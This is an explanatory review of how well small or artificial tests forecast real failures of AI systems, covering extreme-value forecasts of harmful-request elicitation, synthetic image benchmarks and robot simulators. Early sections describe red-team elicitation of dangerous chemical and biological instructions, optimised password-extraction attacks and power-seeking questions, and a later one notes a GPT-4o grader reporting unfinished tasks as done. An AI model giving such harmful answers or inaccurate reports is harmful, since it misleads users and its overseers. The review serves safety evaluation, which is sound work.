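The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, higher values become rarer in a regular way, so the line is approximately straight far enough into the tail.

In an invented example, the tenth-highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries is one in a million, and the highest is one in 10,000. If the fitted line passes through both points, the forecast is:

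| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line for two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over those queries, where *p* is each query's elicitation probability. This chance can be high even if no single query is risky. For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it is 63%. Both forecasts supplement the failure rate, which is the average elicitation probability over all queries.

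In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 requests on two Claude 3 and 3.5 models and the corresponding base models, then forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000.

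Fitting a line to the ten highest scores gave an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, over all settings. A simpler method, which fitted a standard distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a developer think a model is ready for release when it isn't.

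These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 whole answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. They also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with 100,000 different instructions describing the model's role. Their estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

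The forecast assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it accounts for a larger number of queries but not for new kinds. If the allergen assistant launches in a country with different labels, a line fitted to old photographs may be a poor guide to the worst new ones. The line also depends on only ten scores, so another random test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

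Jones and colleagues tested the method on text, so its accuracy on photographs is unknown. It would also require many runs where the tester can't read the model's probabilities and has to estimate them. If the assistant misreads a photograph once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will show no error. The measured probability would then be zero, which has no usable score. Most photographs that look safe after a few runs would therefore add nothing to the line.

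### Training models whose worst failures are easier to forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why the forecast fails. The line may curve beyond the test data, or the test may contain none of the inputs that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million is especially dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, while a deployment that receives ten billion will include about 100. A line fitted to ordinary prompts can't predict failures from that separate group.

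They found this problem in real data when they took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the highest probability was about 60 times the forecast.

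Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. They fitted the line to the test set, measured how far it missed the highest deployment scores, and adjusted the model to reduce that error.

A model can become easier to predict because it has become worse. In an early version of the method, the forecast improved, but the highest probability that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any training signal that would directly raise an input's risk score.

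With this restriction, the researchers trained a small language model to keep a password secret. On average, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself shrank by a factor of roughly eight. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six, as did correcting only the forecast. The new training also greatly reduced the highest chance of a leak.

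They also trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better when the researchers also corrected each forecast using earlier errors, reducing the squared error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for performance training. The experiment extends the forecasting method beyond text, but the agent received an exact map of a simple artificial world, which is very different from interpreting a photograph.

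Results on natural prompts were more modest. The first attempts to train on the toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. Training designed to change the models as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training. The method also requires a large simulated deployment set during training, so it saves effort mainly when a developer will later make many forecasts from small tests. The allergen assistant's developer would first have to collect enough unusual labels to represent the worst ones shoppers might send.

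## Whether synthetic and degraded images predict results on real photographs

A tester who can't get enough photographs from shoppers may generate images or degrade clean ones instead. The tester can calculate a failure rate on these with the same formulas, but it applies to shoppers only if the assistant fails about as often on their photographs. To check this, the tester has to run the same models on both the artificial images and at least some real photographs.

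### Comparing the two sets of scores

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) uses three measures for this comparison. Mean absolute error is the average gap between a model's score on one set and its score on the other. Pearson's correlation is close to 1 when the two scores rise together along a straight line. Spearman's correlation uses only the models' ranks:

Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

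Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two sets. Suppose four assistants find 95%, 92%, 88% and 80% of the allergens on generated labels, and 85%, 82%, 78% and 70% on real ones. Both correlations are 1 because the assistants rank in the same order on both sets and every score differs by the same amount. But the mean absolute error is 10 percentage points, so reporting the unadjusted scores from generated labels would make every assistant look safer than it is. If the best two assistants swapped places on real labels, Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.8.

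None of these measures shows whether an assistant makes the same kinds of errors on synthetic images and real photographs. It could miss 10% of allergens in both sets, but mostly those in small print in the synthetic images and those on curved jars in the photographs. Fixing the small-print errors would then prevent few of the errors that shoppers encounter.

### The line between old and new scores

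Researchers first made this comparison on a large scale with image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as blur, noise and simulated snow. Others used unaltered photographs, including ImageNetV2, a new test set built using the original ImageNet procedure.

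The standard classifiers all did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, but their original scores predicted their new ones almost perfectly. A high score on the new photographs therefore doesn't show that a classifier is unusually robust, because it may simply be more accurate everywhere. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted from the original test

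A line fitted to the standard classifiers is used to predict a classifier's accuracy on the new photographs from its original accuracy. A classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and one above it is more accurate on the new photographs than predicted.

The team then checked whether classifiers with high effective robustness on artificial images also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24 for degradations such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for pixel-level attacks. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors, but training on them did not make classifiers much more robust to new datasets.

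The correlation of 0.24 covers only the differences that remain after accounting for ordinary accuracy. Scores on degraded images may still rank models correctly, because a better model tends to score higher on clean, degraded and new photographs. But clean images would then give much the same ranking.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to examine the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data, which comes from the same source as the training data, and accuracy on new data. They converted both accuracies with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts as a larger step than one from 50% to 51%. After this conversion, the plotted points, each representing a model, lie closer to a straight line.

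Suppose the converted accuracy on new data is always 0.5 lower than on familiar data. A model with 80% accuracy on familiar data would then score about 63% on new data, one with 90% would score 78%, and one with 95% would score 87%. A model that scored 90% on familiar data and 83% on new data would have an effective robustness of about five percentage points, since its expected score on new data was 78%.

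On this scale, accuracy on ImageNet explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. The fit was nearly as close for satellite images from later years and for a set of small photographs with artificial fog. It was much weaker for the same photographs with artificial Gaussian noise. It was also weak for tissue samples from an unfamiliar hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data.

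If ten earlier assistants have scores on both artificial labels and photographs of real ones, a tester can fit a line to those scores and use it to predict a new assistant's score on the photographs from its score on the artificial labels. The prediction will be wrong if the new assistant follows a different line. On one set of wildlife photographs, Miller and colleagues found that models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Today's multimodal models also differ in their training data, and their developers rarely publish the details.

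### Pages photographed with phones

Documents are well suited to testing current models because a tester can print a page with known contents and photograph it. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which tests how well 58 models transcribe text, formulas and tables from 1,475 pages. Each page comes in three versions: a clean image, an image with simulated damage such as ageing or uneven lighting, and a real capture. The real captures include phone photographs of printouts and screens, and screenshots compressed by social media.

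Compared with clean images, the average score fell by 3.3 points on simulated damage and 11.6 points on real captures. A tester with only the simulated images would have underestimated the loss by a factor of more than three. The order of the models changed as well, as these five examples show:

| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Real capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
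| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 |

Of the 58 models, TeleOCR did best on clean pages, GLM-5.3-Flash on simulated damage, and Gemini 3.6 Flash on real captures. Gemini 3.1 Pro came 26th on simulated damage but fifth on real captures. More severe simulated damage might have brought the average drop in performance closer to the drop on real captures, but there is no reason to expect it would have made the model rankings match.

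The simulated images were still useful for narrowing the choice of model. Seven of the ten best models on simulated damage were also among the ten best on real captures. The same kinds of system also lost most on both. Specialised systems that process a page in several stages lost an average of 5.2 points on simulated damage and 14.2 on real captures, while general-purpose VLMs lost 1.8 and 9.3.

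Models did not always make the same errors on simulated images as on real ones. On a slanted photograph of a creased menu, MinerU2.5-Pro left "Hazelnut" out of a dish's ingredients, although it had transcribed the word correctly from the clean and simulated versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread a growth figure of 11% as 112% on a simulated image but read the real capture correctly.

Even real captures can give conflicting results, depending on the documents. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed all 1,355 pages of an older public test and captured each one under five conditions, including scanning, bending and tilting. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a small specialised model, came first with 93.2 out of 100, compared with 89.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Cui and colleagues, who work at the model's developer, Baidu, conclude that compact specialised models withstand physical distortion better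 than much larger general ones. But PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored only 54.2 on PureDocBench's real captures, well below the leading general-purpose models. This may be because it suits the older test's pages better than PureDocBench's newly written ones.

Results also depend on how people capture the page. DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on Cui and colleagues' scans, at 89.6 and 89.5. On tilted pages, Gemini 3 Pro again scored 89.5, but DeepSeek-OCR 2 scored 61.3. A tester who validated artificial images against real scans would learn little about how models handle tilted phone photographs.

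A simulation can also reproduce one system's failures and miss another's. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes an experiment that simulated poor scans of documents and scored answers to questions about them. When Tesseract, a conventional text-recognition program, read the pages, the score fell from 0.825 to 0.244, a collapse like the one on real scans. When a VLM read them, the score fell only to 0.756, but the VLM had done worse on the real scans, which were dirtier and came from longer documents.

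### Generated images

How well fully generated images predict results on real photographs can depend on the generator. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, compared real images of 100 facts with images from an older and a newer version of Google's generator. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored 78% on the real images, 55% on images from the older version and 76% on images from the newer one. A tester who had checked only the older version could reasonably have rejected all generated images.

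Other comparisons suggest that models often keep the same ranking even when their scores change. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports that models agreed with people less often on 50 synthetic street scenes than on 50 photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. In *BYO-Eval* (2025), models counted chess pieces in synthetic images and in photographs of matching real boards. For most models, the two sets of results correlated strongly. However, counting up to eight pieces on a board is a much more orderly task than reading a crumpled packet.

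### Choosing a model for drones

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether synthetic images lead to the same choice of model as real ones in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* In their first test, models had to find debris on roads in drone images. The real set had 76 images with 417 pieces of debris. For the synthetic set, an image generator added debris to frames from real drone videos, and people checked the results and marked the debris by hand. The synthetic set had 200 images with 1,101 pieces, so both sets averaged about 5.5 pieces per image.

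The team scored four models using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms:

| Model | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False alarms per image, real | False alarms per image, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

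All four models scored lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones, mostly because they raised more false alarms, but they ranked in the same order. Gemini found about 62% of the debris in the real images and 61% in the synthetic ones, and the percentage found by each of the other models changed by no more than about six points. Results on the synthetic images were therefore a fairly good guide to how much debris each model would miss in real images, but they greatly overstated how many false alarms it would raise.

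Four models are too few to show that synthetic images generally rank models in the same order as real photographs. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match completely about 4% of the time. The match is probably not luck, but it is little help in predicting where a fifth model would rank, especially if its score is close to another model's.

The order of these four models is uncertain. Zhi and colleagues repeatedly resampled the images to see which differences could be due to chance. Gemini's lead over each of the other models was clear in both sets, but the differences among the other three were not. The researchers also drew random subsets of 76 synthetic images, to match the size of the real set. Gemini came first in every subset, but the full order matched the real one only 71% of the time. The experiment supports choosing Gemini from these four models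 but does not settle which comes second.

In a second test, the synthetic images would have led to a different choice of detector than the real ones. The test compared four other detectors on finding vehicles and pedestrians in 1,610 real drone photographs and 446 synthetic images. This time, every detector scored higher on the synthetic images. Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real images and last on the synthetic ones. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is −0.2, even though the other three detectors kept their order.

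The scores on the real images were within 2.2 points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the researchers did not calculate the uncertainty for this test, so some of the reversal could be chance. The synthetic images also showed different scenes, such as fires and water rescues, whereas the real ones came from a general collection of drone photographs.

Zhi and colleagues also compared the synthetic images with 194 real photographs of the same kinds of situation, and found far too few small objects in the synthetic ones. In the water-rescue scenes, only 0.35% of the synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real ones. They do not claim that this shortage caused the change in ranking. A tester can check for such a gap without running any model. For the allergen assistant, a tester could compare the pixel height of letters on generated and real labels.

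### Photographs that get no answer

A system may also reject some of the photographs it receives in use, which a test on good images would not reveal. For example, from 2018 to 2020 Google tried out a system in Thailand that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, and found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what clinics with limited resources could achieve.

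Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. The system could classify these as ungradable and give no result. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images before deciding whether a patient needed to travel.

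The earlier accuracy figures described images that the system could grade, and they may have been right for those images. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked Google's system after it had screened about 600,000 patients. The study took a random sample of 4,537 patients, with one photograph each, and compared the system's results with those of eye specialists. On gradable photographs, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients, which was similar to the accuracy in earlier studies. The sample included only photographs on which three specialists reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

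The system called 20.9% of the photographs ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the specialists, so it rejected at least 351 that the specialists could grade. The share of ungradable photographs was 32.5% among patients over 60 and 14.9% among younger ones. A laboratory test could therefore predict accuracy on usable photographs well but predict poorly how often a clinic with many older patients would get a result.

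Another AI system, used at a community health centre in India, made the opposite mistake. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders judged the images of 50 out of 686 eyes ungradable, but the system rejected only four of those 50. A result based on an unreadable photograph may be falsely reassuring.

The tester of the allergen assistant should therefore keep unreadable photographs in the real comparison set. If the tester discards them first, results on artificial labels may appear to predict the assistant's performance well, even though shoppers who take dark or blurry photographs get no answer or a guess.

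## Whether simulated scenes predict how robots perform

Robots give the most direct evidence on whether artificial tests predict real results, because a tester can keep almost everything else the same. A robot's control policy is the model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", into movements. The tester can run one policy in an artificial scene and in a physical copy of it, then compare its success rates. Many of the image comparisons in the previous section had to use two different collections of scenes instead.

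Simulating a robot's task is also harder than producing one convincing image. The allergen assistant answers from a photograph, but a robot's movements change what its cameras see next, so a small error in the artificial scene can grow as the attempt continues.

Physical copies of scenes take a lot of work and are rarely exact. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which turns videos of robots into simulated scenes, describes physically recreating the scenes' structures, textures and camera positions as very difficult. The researchers did it for one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and ran three policies in both the simulated and physical scenes. Two succeeded in both, and the third failed in both.

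### Predicting failure without moving the robot

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict how well a robot would work in changed surroundings without running it there. They studied two policies that pick up blocks, soft toys, small cans and artificial fruit from a table. The policies had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and the same pink background on the table. Each succeeded about 65% of the time under those conditions. The prediction method, RoboART, has five steps:

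1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary attempts, and have an image generator, Imagen 3, change one thing in each, following an instruction such as "add a person close to the table".
2. Make four versions of each edit. A VLM, Gemini Pro 1.5, picks the one that best matches the instruction, or rejects all four. The researchers used 100 edited images per condition.
3. Feed each edited image to the policy and record the embedding that the policy computes for it. Measure the distance from this embedding to those of the most similar ordinary images.
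4. Set a distance threshold, above which an image counts as an anomaly. Choose it so that the share of ordinary images above the threshold matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, in this case 35%.
5. Count the anomalies among the edited images. The predicted success rate is one minus the anomaly rate.

The distance in step 3 is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the edited image and an ordinary image, averaged over the five or ten nearest ordinary images. It is close to zero when the policy represents the edited image much like those ordinary images. For step 4, suppose the tester has 100 ordinary images that the policy did not train on. RoboART sorts their distances and uses the 66th smallest as the threshold. If 80 out of 100 images with a different table height have distances above the threshold, the predicted success rate at that height is 20%.

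The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique used here to limit the detector to flagging at most 35% of new ordinary images. The guarantee doesn't cover edited images, and it doesn't link an unusual image to a failed grasp. Only experiments can show whether the anomaly rate predicts failure.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the real robot under twelve changed conditions, running more than 500 trials, with at least 20 per policy in each condition. They used three colours of lighting and three of table background, added four different objects, had a person stand close to the table, and changed the table's height. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person near the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter much more than the person. The size of the height's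 effect might have surprised someone who knew the training data, because the demonstrations showed objects in many positions.

The researchers also ran the anomaly detector on real camera images from the changed scenes, to separate errors in the editing from errors in the detector. The hybrid policy in the table combines conventional motion planning with learned movements, and the plain one uses only learned movements:

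| | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in success rate, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Spearman's correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error in success rate, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Spearman's correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Part of each error comes from the real trials, because 20 attempts give only a rough success rate. Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of up to 0.19 as roughly within this noise. That seems generous for the plain policy, because even at a true success rate of 50%, where chance variation is largest, a perfect prediction would miss the result of 20 attempts by only about 0.09 on average.

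Predictions from real images were no more accurate than those from edited images, so unrealistic editing is probably not the main source of error. But the researchers had only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones, which adds noise to the comparison.

The rankings were good enough to guide training. The team collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART predicted would be worst for the hybrid policy: blue light, a blue background and the changed table height. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. Its success rate also rose in lighting and background colours that the new demonstrations did not cover.

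RoboART uses only the first image of an attempt, so it can't detect a problem that begins halfway through a movement. It also misses changes that don't show in the image, such as a heavier object. The edited images are also flawed, because the image generator changed the colour of the light without changing the shadows and drew added objects inconsistently in the robot's two camera views.

### Order and level

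Spearman's correlation checks only the order of RoboART's predictions. The mean error checks their calibration, meaning whether the success rates themselves are right. Robot researchers often report Pearson's correlation as well, which has this formula:

*r* = Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ (*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the simulated and real success rates of policy *i*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages across policies. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, *r* stays the same if every simulated rate is 20 points too high or half what it should be.

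A third measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), penalises serious mistakes in the order more than trivial ones:

MMRV = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| × *wrong*(*i*, *j*) )

*Rᵢ* is the real success rate of policy *i*, and *wrong*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the tester finds the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator put in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all *n* policies. A value of 0 means the simulator's ranking is correct.

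In this invented example, two simulators test the same four policies:

| | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 90% | 99% | 84% |
| Policy 2 | 80% | 98% | 85% |
| Policy 3 | 70% | 97% | 71% |
| Policy 4 | 60% | 96% | 58% |
| Pearson's correlation | | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mean absolute error | | 22.5 points | 3.5 points |

Simulator A's results correlate perfectly with the real ones and rank the policies correctly, but its failure rates are all a tenth of the real ones. Simulator B swaps the best two policies, whose real failure rates differ by 10 points, so its MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10) / 4, or 0.05. A developer who only wants to pick the best policy should use simulator A, but simulator B is far better for deciding whether any of the robots fails rarely enough to sell.

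Pearson's correlation can also be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). *PiL-World* (2026) instead reports the absolute difference between the simulated and real success rates, which checks calibration directly.

### Running the policy inside a generated video

In robotics, a world model uses the current camera views and the robot's planned movements to predict what the cameras will show next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes one made by training Google's video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots. The policy receives generated views from four cameras and plans its next movements, and the world model generates the views that would follow. After eight seconds of video, a person judges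 whether the robot completed the task. Unlike RoboART, this method simulates the whole attempt.

The researchers compared eight versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics policy and ran more than 1,600 real trials over the whole study. They first tested the policies on five familiar tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. The success rates predicted from generated videos ranked the policies accurately and correlated strongly with the real rates, but they were lower.

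To test changed scenes, the team edited an overhead camera image, used another version of Veo 2 to generate the three remaining views, and ran the policy from those images. They then recreated each edited scene as closely as they could with real objects. The changes were a coloured cloth in the background, an added small soft toy, an added large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle.

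For the policy that did best on familiar scenes, the videos predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The results of the real trials agreed, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson's correlation of 0.86. If the videos misordered only one pair of changes, an MMRV of 0.06 means that the pair's real success rates differed by 12 points. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only four kinds of change, and two unrelated sets of four numbers would reach 0.86 about 7% of the time. Predicted success was again below real success.

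The team also compared five policies under each change. The predictions were most useful for the cloth and the extra toys. With unfamiliar objects, every policy did badly, so there was little difference between them to predict. The videos still showed why the best policy struggled with these objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which had appeared in its training.

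A generated scene also lets testers look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The researchers created scenes that paired a hazard with an ambiguous request, and kept those in which the safe action depended on both the image and the request. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside, which could break the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot did the same things. These tests show that the failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers designed the scenes to provoke them.

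Video generation still fails in some attempts, especially when the robot touches small objects. In one example, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Eight seconds is also too short for many household jobs.

### Unsafe outcomes in simulation and reality

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, measured how often robots behave unsafely, using a conventional physics simulator. Their 200 household tasks have safety rules, such as never dropping or toppling an object. A program checks the rules at every step using the exact positions and contacts in the simulator, so an attempt can be judged safe or unsafe whether or not it succeeds.

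The researchers then tested three policies on a real robot arm. One task was to take an object from crowded tableware, and the other was to open a cabinet drawer without knocking anything over. Each policy attempted both tasks in the normal scene and in a changed one, with either a recoloured target or moved objects. The researchers ran each of the twelve combinations 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the real arm.

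Pearson's correlation between the simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success. The three policies also ranked in the same order by safe success in simulation as in reality, in all four pairings of task and scene. But the counts published for each combination of policy, task and scene imply that the simulated rate of safe success was off by about 11 percentage points on average.

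For rule violations, the correlation was only 0.09. The table shows the number of attempts out of 30 in which each policy broke a safety rule, with the simulated count first and the real count second:

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, normal | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Tableware, changed | 0 → 17 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 16 |
| Drawer, normal | 6 → 4 | 9 → 4 | 12 → 21 |
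| Drawer, changed | 4 → 19 | 6 → 14 | 9 → 4 |

In the changed tableware scene, the three policies broke no rules in 90 simulated attempts. A tester using the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 3%, but on the real robot it was 59%. More simulated attempts would not have revealed the problem, because no policy broke a tableware rule in the main simulated benchmark's thousands of attempts at such tasks. In the changed drawer scene, GR00T N1.6 had the most violations of the three policies in simulation and the fewest on the real robot.

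Some of the difference may come from the scoring and the scenes. A human operator judged the real attempts and the program judged the simulated ones, but scoring alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 0 violations and 53. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately. Each task also had only one basic physical layout, so another arrangement of tableware might give different counts.

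Success probably carried over better because it depends heavily on the policy's general competence, which is much the same in both settings, while whether a glass tips over depends on small details of contact, weight and friction. The simulator did reproduce unsafe behaviour in some cases. For example, GR00T N1.6 knocked an object over while opening the drawer both in simulation and in reality. Peng and colleagues conclude that the unsafe outcomes seen in simulation recur in reality, but not at the same frequency.

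A low violation rate can also mean that the robot did very little. Before training on the benchmark's demonstrations, three policies broke a rule in 17% to 22% of simulated attempts, largely because they often didn't touch any relevant object. In the attempts where they did touch one, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. A tester should record how often the robot touches anything, both in simulation and in reality, before comparing violation rates.

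The allergen assistant's missed allergens are similar to these violations. A sandbox could rank assistants correctly by overall accuracy and still give the wrong rate of missed sesame for each one, so the tester has to compare that rate with real results separately.

### Agreement with a real leaderboard

The highest correlations come from studies that compare simulated scores with RoboArena, a shared benchmark of trials on real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) took the starting images from those trials and ran eight policies inside a world model for 30 seconds at a time, producing 4,186 videos. GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5. When the researchers compared the policies' average scores with the real leaderboard, Pearson's correlation was 0.989 and Spearman's was 0.970. The full evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

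The scale gives partial credit because the generated videos often go wrong. If the robot reaches the right object and the object then dissolves in the video, the world model caused the failure, and the attempt scores 3. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, Pearson's correlation fell to 0.901. Partial credit therefore made the scores better for ranking but harder to read as success rates.

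In a check of about 100 videos, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than people's, and it sometimes reported that a task was finished when nothing in the scene had moved. This leniency didn't change the ranking of the policies, probably because it raised every policy's score by a similar amount.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft, mines and operating rooms. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, so the edited scenes ranked the policies much as ordinary rooms did. Nobody ran the robots in a real mine or spacecraft, so it is unknown whether the ranking would hold there.

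Other simulators have matched RoboArena about as closely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, based on 90 generated videos of each. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) used a physics simulator and found a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real attempts at picking up objects. It had fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, and the correlations for those tasks were positive but less certain.

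High correlations between simulated and real performance are easier to reach when the policies differ widely in how well they perform. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but its comparison included partly trained versions of each policy, which are usually easy to tell from finished ones. The paper appropriately claims only that a policy that does much better in the simulator will probably do better in reality.

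Comparing partly trained versions of a policy can help developers decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy for packing toys did best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot. The developer could have used the simulation to choose which version to keep, even though simulated and real success rates differed for some other policies.

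### Failures that look like successes

The videos from Choromanski and colleagues made robots look worse than they were, but other world models make robots look better, partly because the models' training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. If the gripper misses a cup and closes beside it, the generated video may still show the cup rising with the gripper. This kind of error is the more dangerous one for a safety test because it hides failures.

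Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, measured it with 240 sequences of movements from four policies on three two-armed tasks. They took the true outcomes from a physics simulator, so the test shows how well the videos reproduce that simulator, not a real robot. People then watched the generated videos, without knowing which world model had made them, and judged whether each task succeeded. Li and colleagues compared their own model, DreamTrue, with an earlier one called Ctrl-World:

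| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Error in overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
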